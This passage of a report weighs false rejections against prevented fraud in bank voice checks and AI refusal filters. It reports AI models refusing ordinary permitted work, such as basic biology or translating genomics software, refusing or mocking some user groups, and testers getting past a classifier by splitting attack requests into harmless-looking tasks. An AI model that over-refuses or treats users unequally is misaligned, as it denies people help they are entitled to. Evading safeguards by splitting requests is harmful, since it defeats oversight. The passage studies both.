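The victims' row deserves as much weight as the one below it. Blake explains that someone whose identity a ghost student has used may find out only when a loan appears on their credit report. Resolving the theft can then take far longer than most wrongly rejected users wait. The US tax agency, the IRS, took nearly two years on average to resolve identity theft victims' cases, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress*. The agency's internal watchdog wanted that cut to four months.

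The IRS also holds tax refunds when it suspects that someone else filed the return, and the taxpayer must then prove their identity to get the money. CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* reports that the phone line for these taxpayers received about 2.4 million calls in one filing season, and that callers had considerable difficulty getting help. Many of those will be repeat calls from people who couldn't get through. An understaffed fallback can turn a brief check into a long wait for a refund, even if the rejection rate stays the same.

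Some of the work falls to people who had no say in the threshold. Colleges do the manual checks for a screening system that the federal government chooses. Biometric Update notes that when screening flags too many legitimate students, college aid offices have more work and the risk of delay rises.

An operator that decides based on its own finances will compare the fraud losses it must cover with what rejections cost it, and may leave out what they cost the customer. In the earlier example of a million calls with 1,000 clone attacks, moving the threshold from 2.33 to 3.72 stops about 200 more clones and turns away about 96,000 more customers. If each rejection costs the bank $2 in staff time and the customer $10 in time and trouble, the result depends on the average theft and how much of it the bank must legally repay.

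| Average theft | Share of losses the bank bears | Bank's gain from tightening | Gain for bank and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 100% | $808,000 | −$152,000 |
| $5,000 | 10% | −$92,000 | −$152,000 |
| $8,000 | 100% | $1,408,000 | $448,000 |
| $8,000 | 10% | −$32,000 | $448,000 |

In the first row, a bank that has to refund its customers tightens the threshold even though the extra rejections cost more than the fraud they prevent. In the last row, a bank that can leave most losses with its customers keeps the loose threshold even though tightening it would be worthwhile. Neither rule is right in general. Full liability gives the bank a good reason to stop fraud, but no reason to take the customer's $10 into account.

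Competition fills part of that gap, since customers who are repeatedly rejected may move to another bank. But the bank may lose little if they are few or have small balances. People claiming a state pension can't switch providers, so a public agency faces pressure over exclusion mainly through complaints, politics and the press. The Social Security Administration changed its policy after journalists reported on it.

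Federal Student Aid is unusually explicit about liability. If a student turns out to be fake, the college must return the aid money, even if it had no warning at the time. On its own, that rule would encourage colleges to refuse anyone who looked risky, so a second rule forbids them to have a policy of not processing aid for enrolled or admitted students flagged by the screening. If a flagged student proves their identity to the college's satisfaction, the college must continue processing their aid.

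The second rule limits what the first encourages, but colleges still have some room to avoid the risk. They decide what proof is enough, and they may consider the flag when choosing whom to admit. A real student whom the software wrongly flags could therefore lose a college place as well as a grant, though these figures don't show whether that happens.

### Older people as both protected and burdened

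Concern about older customers failing voice checks should be weighed against how much older people lose to fraud. If the people a strict check turns away are also the people it protects, the burden looks more like a trade-off for their own protection than an injustice.

People aged 60 and over are nearly a quarter of the US population but bore 39% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures for 2025. They lost about $111,000 per complaint, compared with $28,000 for everyone else. Older people may have more savings to lose, or may report only large losses, but the harm is real either way, and someone who loses a retirement fund at 75 will find it hard to earn back.

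The second half is weaker, because a voice check can't stop the scams that account for most of this money. The types of fraud listed earlier make up about four-fifths of the AI-related losses. If the mix is the same for older victims, at most about a fifth of their losses could come from criminals posing as the customer to a bank. In the invented model, tightening stops only about a fifth of attempts with cloned voices.

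A rough calculation shows how often voice clones would have to target older customers for a stricter threshold to save them money. Suppose 1,000 of these customers have genuine scores averaging 4.5 because their voices have changed, and each calls the bank five times a year. Moving the threshold from 2.33 to 3.72 causes about 1,000 more rejections a year, which at $10 each cost them $10,000. If the average theft is $8,000 and tightening stops a fifth of clone attacks, they break even as a group when clones target about six of the 1,000 each year. Nobody seems to have published the actual rate at which clones target older customers.

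The calculation assumes that customers bear the losses from theft themselves. If the bank refunds them, tightening the threshold saves money mostly for the bank, while customers still face the false rejections. Customers would benefit mainly by avoiding the fright and paperwork of a theft, which can be considerable.

It also treats the 1,000 customers as one person. The gains go to the one or two whom a criminal would otherwise have robbed, while the rejections may fall repeatedly on the few whose voices have changed most. Some of them may give up and hand their bank details to a relative or neighbour, which could leave them more exposed to theft than before. Insurance is a fair comparison when everyone pays a similar premium for a similar risk. Here the burden of rejection depends on how much someone's voice has changed, which may be unrelated to their risk of being robbed.

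The Social Security phone checks are probably the closest real test, since they slowed down much the same people the agency was trying to protect. The agency had first proposed that phone claimants verify their identity online or at an office. AARP, which had received a flood of calls from confused and worried members, opposed this, as did other advocates for older and disabled people. The agency adopted the software instead, but within weeks the results had weakened the case for holding everyone's claim. Older people might reasonably accept a similar delay where fraud is as common as it is in student aid, but catching two probable frauds in 110,000 claims is a small benefit for making everyone wait.

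## Whom AI models wrongly refuse

AI companies also have to decide how many legitimate users to turn away to stop attackers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests, that described "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Within days, journalists at The Verge found that Fable 5 wouldn't explain mitochondria, hay fever or how asthma drugs work, according to *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

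Both findings can be right because they concern different parts of the system. The model itself seldom refused harmless requests, but Anthropic had added a separate classifier that sent almost all biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered most of them.

### The model and the filter

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of requests it should decline, or by rewarding it for declining them. The model then writes a refusal the same way it writes any other reply, with no explicit threshold. Chance also affects whether it refuses. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs in which the same model refused one request and answered a nearly identical one.

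Other refusals come from a filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a later version, describes a two-stage filter for hacking requests. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second AI model examines the flagged traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. In most apps, an older model takes over when a conversation is blocked.

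*From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, an explainer from the United Nations University, gives figures for a similar Anthropic system. The system's probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final decision weights the probe's score at 55% and the second classifier's at 45%. A filter that blocks everything above a certain combined score has a threshold in the same sense as a bank's voice check. Tightening the filter means lowering that threshold, as with many deepfake detectors.

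### Published rates of false refusal

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points when it tested an early version of such a filter on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and the increase could have been chance. If it was real, the filter would cause about 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents the next version, says this rate and the extra computation limited how widely Anthropic could use the first version. The new version refuses 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges per million.

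The two figures measure slightly different things. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless queries. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that was refused. Some of those refusals may have stopped real misuse, so false refusals could make up anywhere from almost none to nearly all of them.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic took a sample of real sessions and had an AI model judge which were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. The result depends on what the judging model classifies as harmless, and that model may have trouble with the same ambiguous requests as the filter.

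Outside researchers also find that models refuse few ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models medical questions in nine languages and counted a response as a refusal only if it gave the user nothing of substance. GPT-5.4 refused about 2 of 3,600 questions, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

Refusal rates are much higher on questions designed to trigger refusals. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of its test sets, OR-Bench, includes harmless prompts that sound unsafe, such as a request for help with a website about free speech that would feature "debatable content".

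| System | Requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers (Anthropic) | 5,000 user conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | All user traffic | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.4 (*HealMed*) | Medical questions | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o (*HealMed*) | Medical questions | 0.44% |
| 21 open-weight models (Al Hasan and Biswas) | Harmless prompts that sound unsafe | 0.26% to 40.7% |

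The last row doesn't mean that some model refuses 40% of what people ask it. Al Hasan and Biswas also measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, so their results are more useful for comparing models.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
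| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, much as Paravision's liveness check beat Idemia's. Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). This correlation compares different models, not different settings of the same one, so making a given model stricter could still turn away more legitimate users. The figures for harmful requests are less certain because the two AI judges that graded the replies often disagreed about what counted as harmful.

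### People whose work resembles misuse

A filter can wrongly refuse few requests overall but a large share of those from a small group. Suppose a filter gives ordinary requests an average score of 0, requests from biologists who study dangerous viruses an average of 2.5, and real misuse an average of 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. It blocks any request that scores at or above a threshold, and one legitimate request in 1,000 comes from the biologists.

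| Threshold | Ordinary requests blocked | Biologists' requests blocked | All legitimate requests blocked | Misuse blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 11% | 0.02% | 61% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 28% | 0.13% | 82% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 57% | about 1% | 95% |

At the loosest threshold, the company could truthfully report that it blocks only about one legitimate request in 5,000, even though it blocks one in nine from the biologists. Lowering the threshold to 2.33 stops much more misuse, but it also blocks more than half of the biologists' requests. A filter with a published rate of 0.05% for legitimate requests can therefore still refuse half of the requests from such a group.

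No published study seems to measure how the gap between groups of users changes as a company tightens a real filter. The closest example is of a company loosening one. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Some of these queries were in what it calls a safety margin, which covers requests that are very likely harmless but that it blocks out of caution. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

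In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's training rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. If the tests reflect real use and the new version still catches nearly all risky requests, at least 85% of the requests originally diverted were ones Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 should answer. The company doesn't say how many people this affected or what share of misuse the classifier caught before and after the change.

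Anthropic expects the update to result in far fewer blocks for students, doctors, nurses, and people who want to understand their symptoms or lab results. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and the company acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". The gap in access between virologists and everyone else has therefore probably widened, even though total refusals fell sharply.

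The original classifier also blocked people who weren't asking about biology itself. Rob Patro leads a lab that develops genomics software and maintains salmon, a program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes writing a detailed plan for Fable 5 to translate salmon into another programming language. The system immediately rejected the plan on safety grounds and offered to send it to Opus 4.8.

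The task was programming, so the description of what salmon does presumably set off the classifier. Patro had already translated other programs with older Opus models, and the new version of salmon now exists. The refusal delayed the project and kept Patro from using a better model, but didn't stop the work. The case shows that a classifier can mistake an ordinary task for a dangerous one because of the field it comes from, though a single blog post can't establish how often this happens.

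Whether a security researcher is refused depends on the technique. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which are much harder for people to read. Anthropic's reason is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs. A researcher might, for example, be checking a medical device whose manufacturer keeps the code secret.

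That researcher wouldn't appear in the error rate. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block", so a refusal that follows the rules counts as correct even if the person had a good reason to ask, such as a virologist working on a vaccine. The false rejection rate of a voice check also leaves out customers like Mr S, whom Halifax never allowed to enrol.

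The rules exclude these people because an attacker could make the same requests. Suppose a team asks a model to improve its grant proposal for a live vaccine, and the proposal has to explain how the team will grow the virus. Anthropic gives live vaccines as an example of beneficial work that requires growing a dangerous pathogen. But someone who wanted to grow the virus as a weapon could submit the same text, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

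No threshold can tell an honest team from an attacker who makes the same request, as with the security engineer and the intruder who type the same sentence. The model could still help with the budget, the timetable and the summary while leaving out the laboratory methods. An honest team that already knows how to do the work would then get most of what it needs. A newer lab that needs help with the methods would lose more, and it is also harder to tell from an attacker.

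### Refusing a topic and refusing a user

Much of the research on unequal refusals varies what a request mentions rather than who sends it. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 templates for hateful requests. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 refused more often when the target was Mexicans, Jews or Muslims than when it was Americans, Canadians or Taoists.

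A model should refuse all of these requests, so no legitimate user loses anything when it does. The model is unfair because it protects some groups from abuse less than others, like a deepfake detector that misses more fakes of older people's voices than of other people's.

Al Hasan and Biswas looked at harmless prompts as well. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. Their paper also reports "refusal gaps" of up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for a European model called Teuken, which are easy to misread as differences between groups. They actually correct for the fact that some groups appear in more hateful prompts than others:

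adjusted refusal rate = (refusal rate on the group's harmless prompts × share of all prompts that are harmless) + (refusal rate on its hateful prompts × share of all prompts that are hateful)

refusal gap = observed refusal rate − adjusted refusal rate

Suppose that a model refuses 90% of hateful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about one group are hateful, compared with 50% of all prompts, the group's observed refusal rate is 56% and its adjusted rate is 47.5%. The 8.5-point gap comes entirely from the mix of prompts. The gaps of 1 to 2 points therefore show how far the test data distort the raw rates. Measuring differences in treatment requires comparing groups' refusal rates on the same kind of prompt.

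Refusing a topic can burden the people it concerns, even when the model doesn't know who the user is. In one of the test prompts, the writer says that Judaism is their heritage and they are proud to be Jewish. Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't give a response that people might see as discriminatory. If a model refuses 16% of harmless prompts that mention Jewish people and 8% of others, a Jewish user who mentions being Jewish in half of their harmless messages is refused 12% of the time, compared with 8% for someone who never mentions it.

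In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete sentences such as "A [group] tends to..." in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of 4,900 prompts in English and none in Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

The refusals were more concentrated than Zhang and colleagues report. They give refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". But with 50 templates and 4,900 prompts, each group should appear 50 times, so its refusal rate would have to be a multiple of 2%. The percentages do match each group's share of the 169 refusals, at 30, 20 and 15 refusals respectively. If they are shares, GPT-5.2 refused 60% of the English prompts about a Black person, 40% of those about an Asian person and 30% of those about a Jewish person.

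Zhang and colleagues call these refusals false because the templates contain nothing hostile. That is debatable, since "a Black person tends to..." is easy to complete with a stereotype, and about 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions contained one. The difference between languages is a stronger finding. It suggests that the model reacts more to English words than to the meaning of a request, although the Swahili versions were machine-translated and contained errors.

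A refusal can also harm someone who is neither the user nor a member of a group under attack. In Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, models had to recommend what to do about people who needed housing assistance, for example, or a caregiver. The prompts described each person by nationality and mental health. Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, while two other models refused none. If an agency used Llama for such decisions, the cost of a refusal would fall on the applicant. (Half of the prompts were worded in terms of declining to help, so some of the refusals may have been appropriate.)

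Kashif and colleagues also explain why such evidence is scarce. Researchers who test models for bias often discard refusals before they score the answers. When Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back in, most scoring tools missed the problem. One tool measured bias by counting loaded words, which a polite refusal doesn't contain. Because the model refused to help one group more often, including the refusals lowered the tool's ratio between North Koreans and Americans from 2.16 to 1.95 in one set of prompts, which made the model look fairer.

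### What happens when the model knows who is asking

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of the person asking. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreigner with little education and poor English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than anyone else.

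The refusals were often insulting. In one, Claude told the user that the question seemed to be outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated ones. Claude also refused to answer questions on some subjects, including nuclear power and female health, for less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions for others.

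Most of the biographies were invented, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they exaggerate stereotypes. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. The models tested are more than two years old, and no one appears to have directly replicated the study on newer ones.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) built on this work by separating what users say about themselves from how they write. They asked Gemma-3-12B to respond to unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Some prompts began with a profile, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave no profile but phrased the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. They tested each version on about 2,200 sentences.

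| What the prompt contained | Soft refusals | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Black profile | 630 | 28.6% |
| White or Singaporean profile (average of the two) | 424 | 19.3% |
| African American English, no profile | 116 | 5.3% |
| Standard English, no profile | 95 | 4.3% |
| Singlish, no profile | 16 | 0.7% |

A soft refusal here means any reply that avoids the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. Outright refusals were rare, with only 38 in the whole experiment. The White profile received the most, 15.

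Most of the increase seems to come from having a profile at all. A White or Singaporean profile adds about 15 points over no profile, and a Black profile adds another 9, which is a large difference in treatment by race. Haq and Saldías attribute that difference to safety training that reacts to words like "Black". They may be right, but a reply that asks for the rest of an unfinished sentence may instead come from misreading the prompt, and the user has to try again in either case.

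Haq and Saldías also describe dialect as a "jailbreak" that nearly eliminates refusals. The dialect prompts had no profile, so they should be compared with standard English prompts without one. In that comparison, African American English led to slightly more soft refusals, although the difference could be chance, and only Singlish led to clearly fewer. The study represented each dialect with a single sentence, so the result may come from that sentence's wording rather than the dialect. The second model in the study, Qwen-3-VL-8B, refused nothing.

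*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals with personas that varied by race, gender, religion and disability. It found that the choice of model affected false refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Newer models generally refused less, but newer versions of Gemma refused more.

In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), several models filled in a survey about abortion on behalf of 627 invented personas. Only Llama-3.1-8B refused, and it did so at least once in three runs for 8.1% of the White personas and 75% of those whose race was "Other". The personas also differed in other ways, and some refusals mentioned that the persona was a minor, so race may not fully explain the difference.

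Language is another trait that users reveal without stating it. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused 1.5% of medical questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, but none in English or German. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, though with a different model and task. If each language had 400 questions, Swahili and Zulu account for about 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals. GPT-5.4 refused too few questions for a comparison between languages.

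No published study seems to compare how often models refuse real requests from elderly, ill or disabled users with how often they refuse everyone else's. *No for Some, Yes for Others* includes disabled people among its personas, but its conclusions focus on groups related to race, gender and religion.

Some indirect evidence suggests which people AI models wrongly refuse more often. People with asthma probably ask about asthma drugs more than others do, so Fable 5's original biology filter must have affected them more. Blind people may use AI models to describe photos. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models on pictures of people, and two of them refused often, at rates that depended on who was in the picture. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time for Asian people and 35% for Black people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Many of Qwen2-VL's replies were warnings against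 judging people by their appearance. Such warnings may be sensible answers to some questions, but they don't help someone who wants to know what is in a photo.

### How far the comparison with biometrics holds

Users don't enrol their voice, face or writing, so changes in them don't cause a mismatch. But a filter, like a deepfake detector, can work poorly for a group if its training data contained few examples from that group.

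Memory features could bring back something like enrolment, because some chatbots store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Poole-Dayan and colleagues and Haq and Saldías both warn that a remembered profile could affect every later answer. One remark might then lead to more refusals for months, without the user knowing why. Users can often delete this kind of record, unlike a voice sample, but they would first have to suspect that it is the cause.

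A user whose question a model refuses can also reword it, add context or try again, whereas Beth can't choose to speak in the voice she enrolled with. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Llama refused 8% to 10% of the personas in each run, and 17% at least once in three runs. The share refused at least once would have been about 10% if Llama had refused the same personas every time, and about 25% if each refusal had been random. A second try would therefore have helped some of the refused personas but not others.

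Rewording helps attackers too. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on known vulnerabilities. It never got a complete attack from the model alone, but it reported 11 possible breaches. In 10 of them, the testers had split the task into smaller requests that each looked defensive or educational and that Anthropic's rules allowed. A skilled attacker may be better at this than an ordinary user who writes in a second language or doesn't know which word caused the refusal.

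The people a filter turns away are also rarely the people it protects. A bank customer who fails a voice check at least gets some protection against theft from their account, while a virologist who can't use a model for vaccine research gets only the same small reduction in risk as everyone else, though that risk could be of a catastrophe for a great many people. The argument that a strict check insures the people it burdens is already weak for older bank customers, and it hardly applies to the virologist.

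Most people whom a model refuses can use another one. Fable 5 automatically passes blocked requests to a weaker model, and users can switch to another company's model or run their own. Someone who can't claim a state pension has no such alternative. The typical false refusal therefore does less harm than being locked out of a bank account. But attackers can use the same alternatives, so the filter achieves less unless the blocked model can do something the others can't. In that case, honest researchers also lose something they can't replace, unless they get access through a programme for vetted professionals.

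Kireyev's study of 15 models in two large collections of chat logs gives some idea of how users react to refusals. For about half of the models with precise enough results, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue using the model. For the rest, there was no clear effect. One model seemed to gain activity after refusals, which Kireyev traced to persistent users retrying the request.

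These figures include justified refusals, and the logs don't record whether people who left found an answer elsewhere. Activity is also a poor measure of the burden, because a user who rewrites the same question five times looks more engaged than one who gets an answer at once. Similarly, a bank customer who keeps calling back after failed voice checks adds to the number of calls.

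## How to weigh false refusals against prevented misuse

An operator can choose the threshold that minimizes the total expected harm from false refusals and missed attacks. This gives a clear answer when the operator knows how common attacks are and how much harm they do. But it counts a dollar's worth of harm the same no matter who suffers it, which several moral theories reject.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

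Let *p* be the base rate, *A* the average harm of a successful attack and *R* the average cost of a false rejection. Take all the attempts that receive one particular score. Averaged over all attempts, accepting the ones with this score costs

*p* × (share of attacks with this score) × *A*

and rejecting them costs

(1 − *p*) × (share of legitimate attempts with this score) × *R*

The operator should accept them if accepting costs no more than rejecting, which is true when

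(share of legitimate attempts with this score) ÷ (share of attacks with this score) ≥ *pA* ÷ ((1 − *p*)*R*)

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio of legitimate use to attack. If it rises with the score, as it does in the invented model, the rule amounts to a threshold on the score. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) notes that the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

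Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is a clone attack, a theft costs $10,000 and a false rejection costs $10. The bank should then accept any score that is more than about 0.1 times as common among customers as among clones. If typical customers average 5 and clones average 4.5, a score of 2.33 is 0.3 times as common among customers as among clones. The bank should still accept it, because customers make so many more calls that about 3,000 of them get that score for every clone that does.

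### One decision about a voice check

Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them clone attacks, and a tenth of the genuine calls come from the group of customers who average 4.5. The bank is considering raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09.

| | Threshold 2.33 | Threshold 3.09 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone attacks stopped | 1.5 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Typical customers rejected | 3,400 | 25,300 | 21,800 |
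| Smaller group rejected | 1,500 | 7,900 | 6,400 |

Tightening the threshold stops about 6 more attacks and rejects about 28,000 more legitimate attempts, or roughly 4,400 for each attack stopped. The group that makes a tenth of the calls receives 23% of these extra rejections. If each rejection costs $10, tightening is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than about $44,000. If a rejection costs $100 for the smaller group, perhaps because more of them have to travel to a branch, and still $10 for everyone else, that figure rises to about $134,000.

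These figures cover only two thresholds, and the best one may lie between them. If every rejection costs $10, the rule sets the threshold at 2.33 when a theft costs about $37,000 and at 3.09 when it costs about $49,000.

The score can't distinguish the smaller group from clones, because both average 4.5 and their likelihood ratio is 1 at every score. If the bank could apply the rule to these customers alone, and only clones attacked, it would accept all of them when a theft costs less than about $100,000 and reject all of them when it costs more. A threshold between those extremes rejects some of them for no good reason.

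The result also depends heavily on the base rate. If a million attempts include 1,000 attacks instead of 100, tightening is worthwhile once a theft costs about $4,400. If they include only 10, a theft has to cost about $440,000. A bank may not know which rate is closest to the truth, since it learns of a successful clone only if someone reports the theft and works out how it happened. Tightening may also change the base rate by sending attackers elsewhere.

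### When one attack could do enormous harm

If *A* is large enough, the answer reverses even when attacks are extremely rare. In the earlier filter for biology requests, ordinary requests score 0 on average, virus researchers' requests 2.5 and misuse 4. Suppose one request in a billion comes from someone who wants to start an epidemic.

Lowering the filter's threshold from 3.72 to 2.33 raises the chance of blocking the misuse request from 61% to 95%. Out of a billion requests, it also blocks about 9.8 million more ordinary ones and 456,000 more from the biologists. On average, that is about 30 million additional refusals for each additional misuse request stopped, compared with 4,400 rejections for each attack in the bank's case.

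If a refusal costs an ordinary user $1 and a biologist $100, the extra refusals cost about $55 million. Tightening then pays if answering the attacker would do more than about $160 million of expected harm, which we can write as

*A* = *H* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

where *H* is the harm an epidemic would do, *q*₁ is the attacker's chance of starting one with the model's answer, and *q*₀ is their chance without it. If an epidemic would do $10 trillion of harm, tightening pays as long as the answer raises the attacker's chance of success by more than about 1 in 60,000. Few people would want to bet that the true figure is lower.

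This argument depends on three numbers that nobody knows well. The most obvious is the base rate, the share of requests that come from such an attacker. If that share is only one in a trillion, refusing is justified only if the answer would raise the attacker's chance of success by more than about 1 in 60, which is a much stronger claim. A company can't estimate such a small rate by counting cases, because it may never have seen one.

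Refusing may also fail to prevent the harm, because the attacker can disguise the request. Testers did this with Fable 5.1 by splitting attacks into harmless-looking tasks. If disguised misuse has an average score of 1 instead of 4, lowering the threshold stops about 9% more of it instead of 34%, and the required increase in the attacker's chance rises to about 1 in 16,000.

If a textbook or another company's model would help the attacker nearly as much as the model being asked, *q*₀ is close to *q*₁ and refusing achieves little, however terrible an epidemic would be.

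Small chances of enormous harm can also count against refusing. Suppose the answer would raise the attacker's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, so that tightening saves about $3.4 billion in expected harm. The whole gain would disappear if each of the 456,000 refusals to biologists had a 1 in 1.3 billion chance, too small for anyone to measure, of preventing a vaccine that would have stopped an equally bad epidemic.

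Defenders of strict filters can plausibly argue that a single refusal is unlikely to stop a vaccine from being developed, because biologists have colleagues, laboratories and other tools. But a well-equipped attacker has alternatives too. The severe-harm argument for refusal is most convincing when the model would give an attacker help they couldn't get elsewhere. It is much weaker for general biology questions, whose answers are usually available in a library.

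### Equal rejection rates

The expected-cost rule gives the same result regardless of who made the 28,000 rejected attempts. Hardt and colleagues propose a condition called equal opportunity, under which people who deserve a favourable decision must receive it equally often in every group. For loans, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. For a bank's voice check, it means equal false rejection rates across groups. Lin and colleagues consider this type of condition particularly relevant to voice verification, because voice verification involves a trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections.

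No single threshold can satisfy the condition for the bank, and tightening the threshold widens the gap between the two groups. Hardt and colleagues would instead allow each group its own threshold. If the bank keeps the threshold at 3.09 for typical customers and sets it at 2.59 for the smaller group, it rejects 2.8% of genuine attempts from each group.

Compared with using 3.09 for everyone, this spares the smaller group about 5,100 rejections. If 10 of the 100 clones target that group, an average of about 0.5 more attacks succeed. Under the expected-cost rule, this is also worthwhile unless a theft costs more than about $100,000. But ordinary impostors also get into the smaller group's accounts more often, 0.5% of the time instead of 0.1%. And the bank has to know who belongs to the group, which may mean asking customers about their health.

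A stricter condition from the same paper, equalised odds, requires equal false acceptance rates as well. Hardt and colleagues show that a check meeting this condition can perform no better for any group than it does for the worst-served one. In the invented model, the score can't distinguish the smaller group from clones, so equalised odds would require a check that can't distinguish typical customers from clones either, which would make it useless.

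The bank could also satisfy equal opportunity without helping the smaller group. It could leave that group's threshold at 3.09, which rejects 7.9% of their attempts, and equalise the rejection rates by raising the threshold for typical customers to 3.59. It would then turn away about 46,000 more typical customers, and nobody in the smaller group would get through more often. The change would stop about nine more clones, which might justify it on security grounds, though not on fairness grounds, if a theft cost more than about $50,000.

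*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down and argues that it is common. Its example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The system's designers can flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. When they can't reasonably flag more, they can still close the remaining gap by missing more cancers among white patients. This would satisfy the mathematical definition of fairness without helping any Black patients.

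Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the software narrowed the gap between groups partly by making results worse for the group that had been doing better. This happens because developers usually look for the most accurate system that also satisfies the fairness condition. The way to equalise the rates with the least loss of accuracy is to change the decisions the software is least certain about, and it is uncertain about people in both groups. A report that gives only the size of the gap would hide the fact that one group's results got worse.

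They propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead. If the bank decides to reject no more than 5% of genuine attempts from any group, it can use a single threshold of about 2.86, which rejects 5% of the smaller group's attempts and 1.6% of typical customers'. Compared with a threshold of 3.09, this lets through about three more clones and rejects about 13,800 fewer attempts. The bank still has to know each group's rejection rate, but not which group a caller belongs to.

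The best argument for requiring equal rates is the incentive it creates. Hardt and colleagues point out that their condition puts the burden of poor accuracy in a disadvantaged group on the operator, which then has a reason to collect better data. A bank that had to lower its security until both groups passed equally often would soon want a better matcher. A minimum standard creates the same kind of incentive, but only until the bank meets it.

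Neither approach shows why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues construct two imaginary lending systems. One uses a person's group directly to predict repayment, and the other uses only a factor such as wealth. The statistics of scores, groups and outcomes are identical in both, so no test based on those alone can tell the systems apart. Lin and colleagues note that equal group rates can also hide unequal treatment of individuals, for instance when the same few people fail every time.

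### Priority for people who are worse off

Equal rates matter only for how groups compare with each other. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) describes a different concern, the Priority View, which holds that "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are".

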